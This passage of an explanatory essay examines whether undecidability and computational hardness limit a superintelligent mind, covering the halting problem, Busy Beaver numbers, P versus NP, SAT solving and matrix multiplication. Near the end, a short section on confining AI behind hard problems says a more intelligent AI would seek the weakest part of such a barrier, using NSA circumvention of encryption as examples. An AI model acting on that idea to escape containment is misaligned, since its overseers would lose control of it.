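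In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued mathematically that there is an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, with superintelligence above the human level. Universality puts all universal computers on one level, but Wiedermann got his hierarchy by using a more powerful kind of machine. It receives extra information, called advice, that may be impossible for any program to produce. The advice represents unpredictable changes to a system as it evolves.

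A short piece of correct advice can answer a very large number of questions. Suppose someone wants to know which programs of up to 1,000 bits will eventually stop and which will run forever. If an oracle told them only how many stop, a number that takes at most 1,001 bits to write, they could run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, and they would know that the rest run forever. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can answer this question for programs of every length, so a machine given the correct count for each length would be more powerful than any ordinary computer.

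But nothing we know of supplies such advice. If evolution and the environment follow computable laws, a universal computer could produce the same changes itself. Random changes wouldn't help either, because Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved in 1956 that a machine tossing fair coins can reliably compute only what an ordinary machine can. Wiedermann set an upper bound on human intelligence in a class that includes problems harder than telling which programs stop, and concluded that even exponential growth in computing power would not lead to superintelligence. This may be true of superintelligence as he defined it, but a machine that outdoes the best people at practically everything could be an ordinary computer.

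### Questions that no program can always answer

A short proof shows that no computer can solve the halting problem, which is the problem of telling which programs stop. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program stops. We could then write a second program, D, that contains H and uses a standard programming trick to access its own text. D runs H on that text and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

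Legg's proof that every predictor fails on some simple sequence uses the same idea. Harper compares D to a stubborn customer who climbs out of the window whenever a fortune-teller predicts he will leave by the door.

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers every case correctly. The term doesn't apply to a single case, because any particular program either stops or runs forever. A trivial program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" must therefore give the right answer, though it may be hard to know which. Many programs are easy to judge, and software developers routinely use tools that predict how programs will behave, but no such tool can be right about all programs.

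In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel had found a similar limit on proof. His first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, applies to any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. Some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Gödel built a sentence in pure arithmetic that amounts to "This sentence has no proof."

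Turing's result also shows why. Suppose a set of axioms proved only true statements and settled whether each program stops. A computer could go through all possible proofs in order until it reached the one about the program in question. That computer would be H, which can't exist, so the axioms must leave some programs unsettled.

Neither argument depends on how fast the computer is or how long it runs. A mind 100 times or even a trillion times more capable than a human faces the same undecidable questions as a human. This limit applies to every mind that a computer could imitate.

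### The Busy Beaver

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that shows how soon this ceiling might matter. Every Turing machine with n states and two symbols starts on a tape of 0s, and those that never stop are ignored. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping. The two-state machine in the table above runs for six steps, and no two-state machine that stops runs longer, so S(2) = 6.

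Anyone who knew S(n) could solve the halting problem for n-state machines by running each one for S(n) steps, because any machine still running after that will never stop. Therefore, no program can compute S(n) for every n. An overestimate would also work, so no program can produce one for every n either, and S must eventually outgrow every function that a computer can calculate.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give all the known values:

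| States | Longest run before stopping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

Experts have been too pessimistic about this game more than once. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a solution 20 years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. An online group proved it in 2024, and most of its contributors had no academic post.

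There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. The group cut this to 181,385,789 by leaving out those that only repeat the behavior of others. They then had to determine whether each remaining machine stops. They could show that a machine stops by running it. For most of the others, they wrote programs that search for a set of situations that the machine can never leave and in which it never stops. For example, if a machine can stop only by reading a 0 in state B, but always reads a 1 in that state, it will run forever.

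None of the general methods worked on thirteen machines, so each needed its own proof. One of these, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. A computer running a billion steps per second would take about 10³⁵ years to reach the loop, and one 100 times faster would take about 10³³ years. People instead found a proof that didn't require running the machine that far.

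The final version of the proof is written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step. That program, Coq (now named Rocq), confirmed that the group had missed no machine. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, another such language. The two remaining machines took until July 25.

### Six states

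With one more state, the numbers become unmanageable. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, that stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. The arrows stand for repeated powers. A tower of four 2s is 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, or 65,536. A tower of 65,536 twos is a number far too long to write out, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is that number. The 2022 record was just over a tower of fifteen 10s, and Quanta Magazine (2025) noted that even this has more digits than the universe has atoms.

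A computer running a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ steps, and one 100 times faster would have completed about 4 × 10²⁸. A tower of just three 10s is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A mind that tried to find S(6) by watching machines run would gain almost nothing from being 100 times faster.

Contributors have in effect tried this. As of October 30, 2026, 608 six-state machines remained unsettled, counting near-duplicates once. Contributors had run all the unsettled machines for 10¹³ steps, and hundreds of them for 100 times as long, and still didn't know whether they would stop. Rerunning existing methods with more computing power settled 11 of the 2,728 machines on an earlier list. When mxdys first applied a new method to a later list, it settled 113 of 1,534 machines. The lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but better ideas seem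 to have helped more than additional computing power.

Antihydra, one of the unsettled machines, is an example of the problems those ideas have to solve. It starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops only if at some point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, like heads and tails in a series of coin tosses, this will almost certainly never happen. Almost everyone who has studied Antihydra therefore expects it to run forever, but nobody has proved that it will. The question resembles the Collatz problem, which is famously difficult and concerns a similarly simple rule.

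The hundredfold mind could give Antihydra a century's worth of thinking each year, and no theorem implies that this effort would be wasted. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that contributors settled noticeably more six-state machines in September, largely because they used AI solvers more. A complete answer for six states may be possible, but no mind that a computer could imitate has a method that works for every number of states.

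### Where the usual axioms run out

At some number of states, the standard axioms of mathematics will no longer be enough to determine which Turing machines stop. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of their subject from a few axioms about sets, known as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory or ZF. A Turing machine can go through every possible proof in ZF and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

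BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces the search for the smallest such machine. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first in 2016, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was down to 432. In October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. ChatGPT helped find two of these machines, and Claude helped formalize the last three. If ZF is consistent and proves nothing false about such machines, it can't prove the value of S(215) or any later Busy Beaver number.

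Nobody knows the smallest number of states, between 6 and 215, for which the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) can't determine the Busy Beaver number. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had conjectured that it is at most 20. After the record running time for a six-state machine jumped in 2025, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower his guess.

This limit applies to a set of axioms, and a mind can adopt new ones. Most mathematicians already believe that ZF is consistent, and therefore that the 215-state machine runs forever. Anyone who adds ZF's consistency as an axiom can prove in one line that the machine runs forever. But there is then another machine whose behavior the stronger theory can't settle. Contributors have built such a machine with 493 states for a theory that extends ZF with much larger infinite sets.

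So a mind could keep adding axioms, and a more intelligent mind might well choose them better. But no reliable rule for choosing them would eventually settle whether each machine halts, because a computer following that rule would solve the halting problem. At each stage the mind would have to judge whether a new axiom was true without being able to prove it from the old ones, as human mathematicians do now.

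### Does Turing's theorem rule out superintelligence?

In September 2026, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA revived the old argument that the halting problem makes an all-powerful digital mind impossible. Its article, *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), presents this as a refutation of the technological singularity, which it describes as the idea, promoted by futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, that self-learning machines will solve every problem.

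The theorem refutes that idea as stated, because no computer can answer every question. But a superintelligence only has to be much better than people. A program could settle vastly more cases of the halting problem than any person without settling them all, just as a chess program can beat the world champion without playing perfectly.

The halting problem would keep computers below the human level only if people could solve it. Ewert (2024), in *Programmer*, argues that they can. He claims that no computer can tell when another computer will halt but humans can, so any halting detector we build must be weaker than our own minds. An earlier article from the same outlet, Mind Matters (2021), concedes that people often can't tell whether a search will end. It still presents an unexplained human advantage as intuitive, since programmers routinely write complex programs that stop when they should.

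Programmers manage this largely because they choose what to write. They use loops that count down to zero and avoid constructions they can't follow. In the Busy Beaver game, people can't choose the programs, and they do much worse. No human knows whether Antihydra stops. For the five-state machines, people had the ideas, but programs applied them to all but 13 of the 181 million cases. An earlier generation of experts had found even four states daunting.

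Ewert's argument also has a logical problem. If a computer can simulate a person's brain, someone could write a version of D that simulates the person considering D and then does the opposite of what they answer. The person would either be wrong about that program or never answer. Ewert could reply that no computer can simulate a brain, but this is what his argument was supposed to prove.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a similar case from Gödel's theorem in 1961. He argued that we can see that any consistent machine's Gödel sentence is true, although the machine can't prove it. C. H. Whiteley answered the next year with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Anyone else can assert it consistently, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas. Also, we can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true only if we know that the machine is consistent, and for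 a complicated machine we usually don't.

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result about stopping to every other interesting question about what programs compute. InternetUA concludes from this that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees that it will behave safely under all conditions. Rice's theorem does rule out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has a particular property. The Busy Beaver group did this for millions of machines that they hadn't designed. A checker may also reject any program it can't verify, and the developer can then write one that is easier to check. Verifying a large neural network could still be very hard because of its size and disorder, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

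## What a factor of 100 buys on easy and hard computing problems

Few questions people need answered are undecidable. A program that tries every possibility will eventually answer many of the rest, so the practical limit is time.

Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 20 places, counting the depot, and wants the shortest round trip. There are 19 choices for the first stop after the depot, 18 for the next, and so on down to one. Driving a loop backwards doesn't change its length, so the number of different routes is half of 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 61 million billion. A computer that checked a billion routes per second would need almost two years. One 100 times faster would finish in about a week. But in two years, the faster computer could handle only one more place, for a total of 21, because 22 places would take it about eight years.

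### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists consider a method fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years on a computer running a billion steps per second.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can solve in polynomial time. "Is any stop more than 50 kilometers from the depot?" is in P, because a computer can answer it by checking each stop once. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip shorter than 300 kilometers?" is in NP, because a computer given such a route can add up the distances. Every question in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the reverse is true.

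A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard. Proofs of NP-hardness translate one problem into another. Suppose a host wants to seat 30 guests at a round table so that everyone sits between two friends. Each guest can be represented as a place on a map, with friends one kilometer apart and everyone else two kilometers apart. A 30-kilometer round trip through all the places exists exactly when a suitable seating plan does, so a fast program for finding the shortest route would also find seating plans quickly.

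In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow puts the number of problems linked in this way in the tens of thousands. Either all of them have fast algorithms or none do. One of his examples is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.

### The gain from 100 times the computing

The table below shows how much larger a problem a computer can solve in the same time with 100 times the computing power and the same method.

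| Steps for size n | Example | Size before | Size after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | Reading down a guest list | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 times |
| n log n | Sorting the list by name | 1,000,000 | 76,000,000 | 76 times |
| n² | Comparing every pair of guests | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 times |
| n³ | Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers by the school method | 1,000 | 4,640 | 4.6 times |
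| 2ⁿ | Trying every setting of n switches | 100 | 106 | 6.6 more |
| n! | Trying every order of n stops | 20 | 21 | 1 more |

To derive the entry for n³, let n be the largest problem size the computer could handle before and m the largest it can handle now. The computer can now take 100 times as many steps, so m³ = 100 × n³, which gives m = 4.64 × n. This ratio is the same for every n.

For 2ⁿ the same reasoning gives 2ᵐ = 100 × 2ⁿ. Since 100 is about 2 to the power 6.64, m is about n + 6.64. This gain is fixed, so it matters less for larger problems. Each further factor of 100 adds another 6.64, so a mind a million times more capable than a human could handle only about 20 extra switches.

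With 100 times as much computing, one can also solve some problems that are far more than 100 times as large. To find a name in a sorted list, one can look at the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. Twenty steps are enough for a million names, and 100 times as many steps would be enough for 2²⁰⁰⁰ names, a list that could never exist. That gain is useless because looking up a name was already easy.

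Each line of the table describes one method of solving a problem, and a better one may exist. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method for finding the shortest route. It stores the best way of covering each group of places and reuses it. For n places it takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 places. That cuts two years of checking to less than half a second, a far larger gain than a factor of 100 in speed. Even with the Held–Karp method, 100 times the computing adds only about six places.

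Smaller improvements in method reduce the exponent. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to an exact target, such as whether some of the coins in a purse add up to the exact price. Trying every selection takes about 2ⁿ steps, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's list of OpenAI's October results, includes a method that takes about 2^(0.49n). With that method, a computer 100 times faster can handle 13 or 14 more numbers in the same time, instead of 6 or 7.

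### Guessing an encryption key

An encryption key is a string of bits that unlocks a coded message. With a good cipher, as with the bicycle lock, a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and a search has to try half of them on average.

At a trillion guesses per second, finding a 128-bit key would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years. With 100 times the computing power, it would still take 5 × 10¹⁶ years, around four million times the age of the universe. Adding seven bits to the key would cancel even that speedup, because it multiplies the number of possible keys by 128.

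A factor of 100 matters more when a search is already feasible. DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, used 56-bit keys. A machine making the same trillion guesses per second would find a key in ten hours on average, and a machine 100 times faster would need six minutes.

### What is proved and what is only believed

Some problems provably need exponential time. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that computers given enough extra time can solve problems they couldn't solve before. The proof uses the same trick as Turing's. A contrary program reads the text of any other program, runs it on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within 2ⁿ steps can match all of the contrary program's answers, because their answers differ when the input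 is that program's own text. The contrary program takes only somewhat longer than 2ⁿ steps.

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. This lower bound applies to every mind that a computer could imitate.

The contrary program's task is artificial, but Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that chess is just as hard if the board can be any size and no rule limits the length of a game. They found a way to turn any computation of exponential length into a chess position from which White can force a win exactly when the computation's answer is yes. A fast way to judge such positions would therefore contradict the time hierarchy theorem. So the time needed for perfect chess grows exponentially with the board, whatever anyone discovers about P and NP. The result doesn't apply to the ordinary board because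 its size is fixed.

Nobody has a comparable proof for delivery routes or any other problem in NP. These problems are hard only if P and NP differ, and that question was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow considers it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. He firmly believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient method, including every possible setting of the numbers inside a neural network. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) adds that three known barriers exclude whole families of proof techniques.

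Other experts are more hopeful. A week before Fortnow's post, AI systems had proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Patrick, a reader of Fortnow's blog, argued that AI will probably soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months, so to be as confident as Fortnow, one would have to be sure that people couldn't settle the question in hundreds of years. Mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, though that also required ruling out every denser arrangement. A mind 100 times more capable than a human would do centuries of work within a few years, and Fortnow's reasons don't show that this would be too little to settle P versus NP.

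Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the consensus in this field has been wrong before. Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying a list of true-or-false conditions, requires exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that assumption in October, although its algorithm isn't fast enough to show that P = NP.

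Even a proof that P = NP might change little in practice. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) points out that such a proof wouldn't necessarily provide a shortcut fast enough to use. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n is polynomial, but it needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is 2. Having 100 times the computing power would increase the largest input it could handle by less than 5 percent.

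### From hard problems to a low ceiling

The engineer Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, thinks that hard problems set an upper limit on what any mind can do. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams argues that debates about superintelligence rely on a word with no technical meaning, whereas a problem's hardness is exactly defined and applies to any solver. His examples are finding the shortest round trip, satisfying a list of logical conditions, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Because such problems come up everywhere, Adams expects that they would limit a superintelligence much as they limit people. He also suggests using hard problems to contain AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

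Yampolskiy similarly argues in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that if P ≠ NP, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and that improvements will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a long reply to such arguments, quotes two more. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold thought that people working on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work. The writer Ramez Naam noted that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating chemistry is still hard.

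Naam also applied the point to minds that design better minds. If designing a mind of intelligence n takes n² units of effort, a mind of intelligence 2 can design one of only about 1.4 (√2), or 70 percent of its own level. A mind of intelligence 100 could design one of only 10. As Gwern points out, though, an AI could produce a mind as intelligent as itself by copying its own files, so the formula can't be right as it stands. It may still describe how the effort needed for further improvements rises, but then it doesn't determine how far they can go.

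Gwern breaks the general argument into steps and thinks every one is questionable or false. In the argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, and nobody can solve large cases of them, so the best possible mind solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals. That brings only slightly greater rewards, which have small consequences in the long run. The table supports the step about slightly larger cases, at least for a mind that has to try every possibility.

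### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some inputs, but those may not be the ones anyone needs to solve. Gwern notes that researchers have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. More hardware can't explain this, contrary to Yampolskiy's claim, because a trillion times the computing power would extend a search of every possible route from 20 cities to only 28.

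The same is true of SAT, the general problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a list of conditions holds. Programs called SAT solvers guess a value for one variable and work out everything that follows from it. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver traces which choices caused it and adds a new condition that forbids that combination. A condition that three particular variables can't all be true, for example, rules out an eighth of all possible assignments at once.

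Companies routinely use these solvers to check hardware and software. Gwern cites a 2012 study by Jussi Rintanen in which a solver planned the work of a set of satellites. The problem had almost 20 million variables, so the number of possible assignments had about six million digits. The solver finished in 14.5 seconds and never undid a guess. Practical problems are often this easy because they have a lot of structure. A satellite pointing at one target, for instance, can't point at any other, so a single choice settles many variables.

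Naam named protein folding as another exponentially hard problem. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. With 100 times the computing power, a search through every shape could handle a chain only about four links longer. In 1998 theorists proved that even simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard. Yet in 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test almost as accurately as laboratory measurements.

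AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured, rather than searching through all the shapes. Natural proteins are also unusually easy cases, because evolution favored chains that fold reliably. The program does less well on proteins with few known relatives. Its success is consistent with the hardness proofs, which cover arbitrary chains, but it counts against using those proofs to predict what biologists or machines can do.

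### Cases that stay hard

Some typical cases are hard too. Suppose a SAT problem is generated at random, and each condition involves three variables and rules out one of the eight combinations of their values. On average, each condition eliminates an eighth of the remaining assignments. With 100 variables and 300 conditions, an average of about five trillion assignments satisfy them all, so a solution is usually easy to find. With 600 conditions, the average number of solutions is about 0.00002, so at most about one such problem in 50,000 has a solution.

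Between these extremes, at roughly 4.27 conditions per variable, random problems change abruptly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. The hardest cases are near this point. Proving that one of them has no solution is already impractical with several hundred variables, tens of thousands of times fewer than in the satellite problem. Random problems have little structure, so finding a contradiction in one part of the search does little to narrow the rest.

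In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that this difficulty is unavoidable for the style of reasoning that most SAT solvers use. For random problems with too many conditions to have a solution, the shortest proof of that kind almost always grows exponentially with the number of variables. If, for illustration, the work doubled with every 20 extra variables, a mind 100 times more capable than a human could use these methods on problems with about 133 more variables. The theorem covers only this style of proof, though, and such a mind might find a different one.

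Cryptographers want problems that are hard in typical cases, because a cipher that protects only a few unusual keys is useless, so P ≠ NP wouldn't by itself make any widely used cipher secure. Many systems depend on particular problems, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, that nobody has proved to be NP-hard.

Adams's claim that serious people mostly don't worry about strong AI making cryptography obsolete now looks overconfident for some systems. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses don't affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers and aren't an immediate threat to the public. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*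 (Otto, 2026) reports a separate, theoretical attack on two of those new standards, which weakens the mathematics behind them only slightly. Guessing keys is still hopeless, but a mind with better ideas could sometimes find a mathematical weakness instead.

### Good enough answers

A delivery company can make do with a route that is nearly as short as the best one. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible tour. On a 1,000-kilometer route, that would be at most 474 meters. Drivers probably wouldn't notice the difference, but eliminating that last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing.

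For some problems, however, even good approximations are hard to guarantee. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a large class into two groups that separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division would. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of this kind, doing even slightly better than the standard methods is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no mind will find a fast method that always beats 87.8 percent. But this too is a limit on the worst case, and a method can do much better on most real classes.

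Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, which are fixed multiples of the running time. The hundredfold mind's whole advantage is such a factor, so it can face the same complexity limits as a human and still get far more done. A polynomial method can even be slower than an exponential one for some input sizes. At n = 100, a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10²⁰ steps, while an exponential method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps needs fewer than 14,000.

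OpenAI's October 2026 algorithm for SAT is an extreme example. In theory it overturned a widely held assumption, but it saves no time in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

Gwern adds that a capable mind can also acquire more computers. More computing makes a large difference on polynomial problems, but this reply is weak for exponential ones, since a thousand times the computing lets an attacker guess keys only ten bits longer.

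### Changing the problem

People often get around a hard problem by changing it. In Gwern's example, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot always knows where it is. A self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for poorer vision. A delivery company could put parcel lockers in a few places to avoid visiting most addresses.

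Adams proposes to confine AI behind hard problems. These can make one part of a barrier very strong, but a more intelligent AI would look for the weakest part. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency got around encryption without breaking the underlying mathematics. The agency intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware in them, tapped cables between data centers, and obtained keys by legal orders or theft. An attacker still can't guess a 128-bit key, but could copy it from the owner's computer.

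### When a small advantage is enough

Gwern argues that even if a superior mind could do only slightly better at each task, the consequences might still be large, especially in a contest. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was about 2,882, and a leading program in 2016 was rated 3,358. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the program an expected score of 94 percent. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Neither player comes close to solving chess, so the program can win this often without the exponential computation that perfect play requires.

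Business works similarly when profits are thin. A company that spends $97 for every $100 it earns makes $3. If better planning cuts its costs by 1 percent, the profit rises to $3.97, an increase of about a third. The company can invest the extra money, so its advantage can grow from year to year if rivals don't find the same savings. Where nobody is competing, a slightly better answer may bring only a slightly larger benefit.

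Gwern uses animals to illustrate a difference of roughly a factor of 100. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Adding neurons seems to bring diminishing returns, since a cat has about 11 times as many as a mouse and isn't obviously 11 times as clever. Even so, people have gone to the moon. Neuron counts are a crude measure, and language and accumulated knowledge explain much of the difference between what people and cats have achieved. But people's extra intelligence has had large consequences even though they face the same exponential problems as cats.

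## Better algorithms, and proofs that none exist

Held and Karp's method for delivery routes saved far more time than a computer 100 times faster would have. A mind with better ideas might find other methods like this, but mathematicians have proved that for some problems no method can beat the best one already known.

### Bounds from above and below

An upper bound is a number of steps proven to be enough to solve a problem. The proof is usually an algorithm that solves the problem in that many steps. Suppose a tennis club wants to find the best of its 64 players, and the better player always wins. A knockout tournament takes 63 matches, because each match eliminates one player and 63 must be eliminated, so 63 matches is an upper bound.

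The lower bound is also 63. Anyone who has never lost might be the best player, so the club can't be sure of its champion until each of the other 63 players has lost at least once, and each match has only one loser. Since the two bounds are equal, 63 is the minimum number of matches needed. A mind 100 times more capable than a human could plan the schedule faster, but it couldn't be sure of the champion after 62 matches.

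When the upper and lower bounds for a task meet, no mind can do better on that task within the rules the proof assumes. Here the proof assumes that the club learns about the players only from these matches. If the club had last year's results, it might need fewer matches, just as wear on the dials would help someone open the bicycle lock.

For most problems there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds, and the number of steps actually needed lies somewhere in between. Better algorithms reduce the upper bound, and new proofs raise the lower one. Even a tiny gap can last for decades. Suppose an engineer knows the price of every possible cable between pairs of villages and wants the cheapest network that connects them all. Any reliable method has to read every price, so the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of cables.

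Until November 2026, the best method that made no random choices took very slightly longer than that. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song then eliminated the difference, using ideas that came almost entirely from an OpenAI model. This had been a major open problem, but the practical gain is small because the extra factor in the old method is at most about four for any network that could exist.

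### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Suppose one grid lists how much egg and flour two cakes need, and another lists what each ingredient costs in two shops:

| | Egg | Flour |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 1 | a | b |
| Cake 2 | c | d |

| | Shop 1 | Shop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | e | f |
| Flour | g | h |

Multiplying the grids gives the cost of each cake in each shop. For example, cake 1 costs af + bh in shop 2. Each of the four costs takes two multiplications, so there are eight in total. For two grids with n rows and n columns, the school method takes n multiplications for each of n² results, or n³ altogether. Computers do this calculation constantly, and it makes up most of the work of running a neural network.

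In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough for the two-by-two case. Two of his seven products are a(f − h) and (a + b)h. Their sum is af − ah + ah + bh, which equals af + bh, the cost of cake 1 in shop 2. This result still takes two multiplications, but Strassen uses each product again for a different result. Over the whole grid, this reuse saves one multiplication but requires some extra additions.

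The saving grows with the size of the grid. To multiply two grids of 1,024 rows and columns, Strassen's method divides each into four blocks and treats each block as a single number. It then needs seven block products instead of eight, and it computes each of those the same way, using smaller blocks. After ten rounds of halving, it has used 7¹⁰ multiplications, or 282 million, while the school method would have used 8¹⁰, or just over a billion. For grids with n rows and columns, the number of steps grows as n^2.81.

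The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries to write down, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how decades of work lowered the upper bound to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25.

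OpenAI's argument, which is 13 pages long according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), proves that fast methods exist but doesn't construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit method. Its main trick involves polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z.

Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄, where all five have two terms, like 3 + 2z. We can get all four products from three multiplications by multiplying A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄. We then shift the second result by one power of z and the third by two, and add all three together. The middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − z³AP₄. The first part has no power above z² and the second has none below z³, so we can read off AP₁. The three earlier results then give us AP₂, AP₃ and AP₄ in turn.

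This isn't yet a saving, because the differences are longer than the original polynomials. With more polynomials, however, a gap opens between the two parts of the sum that has room for part of another product, so c multiplications yield c + 2 products or partial products. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and converts the result into a method for matrices. For c = 10 the exponent is about 2.367, which beats the old record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c increases.

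*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that this approach can't get the exponent below 9/4, but a different approach still could have. The existing lower bounds didn't rule that out, because they showed only that multiplying two grids takes at least a fixed multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², which is consistent with an exponent of 2.

OpenAI ruled it out in November by proving that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier describes the proof as a long argument by contradiction. It assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated shrinking would eventually make the network smaller than a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately, so the faster method can't exist. The proof also gives a bound for each size of grid. For 1,000 rows and columns, any method needs at least 2.8 million multiplications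 or divisions, not counting additions.

The table below ignores constant factors. The last column shows how much larger a grid each method could handle with 100 times the computing power.

| Best exponent | When | Steps for n = 1,000,000 | Gain in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 10¹⁸ | 4.6 times |
| 2.81 | 1969 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 5.2 times |
| 2.371 | 2024 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7.0 times |
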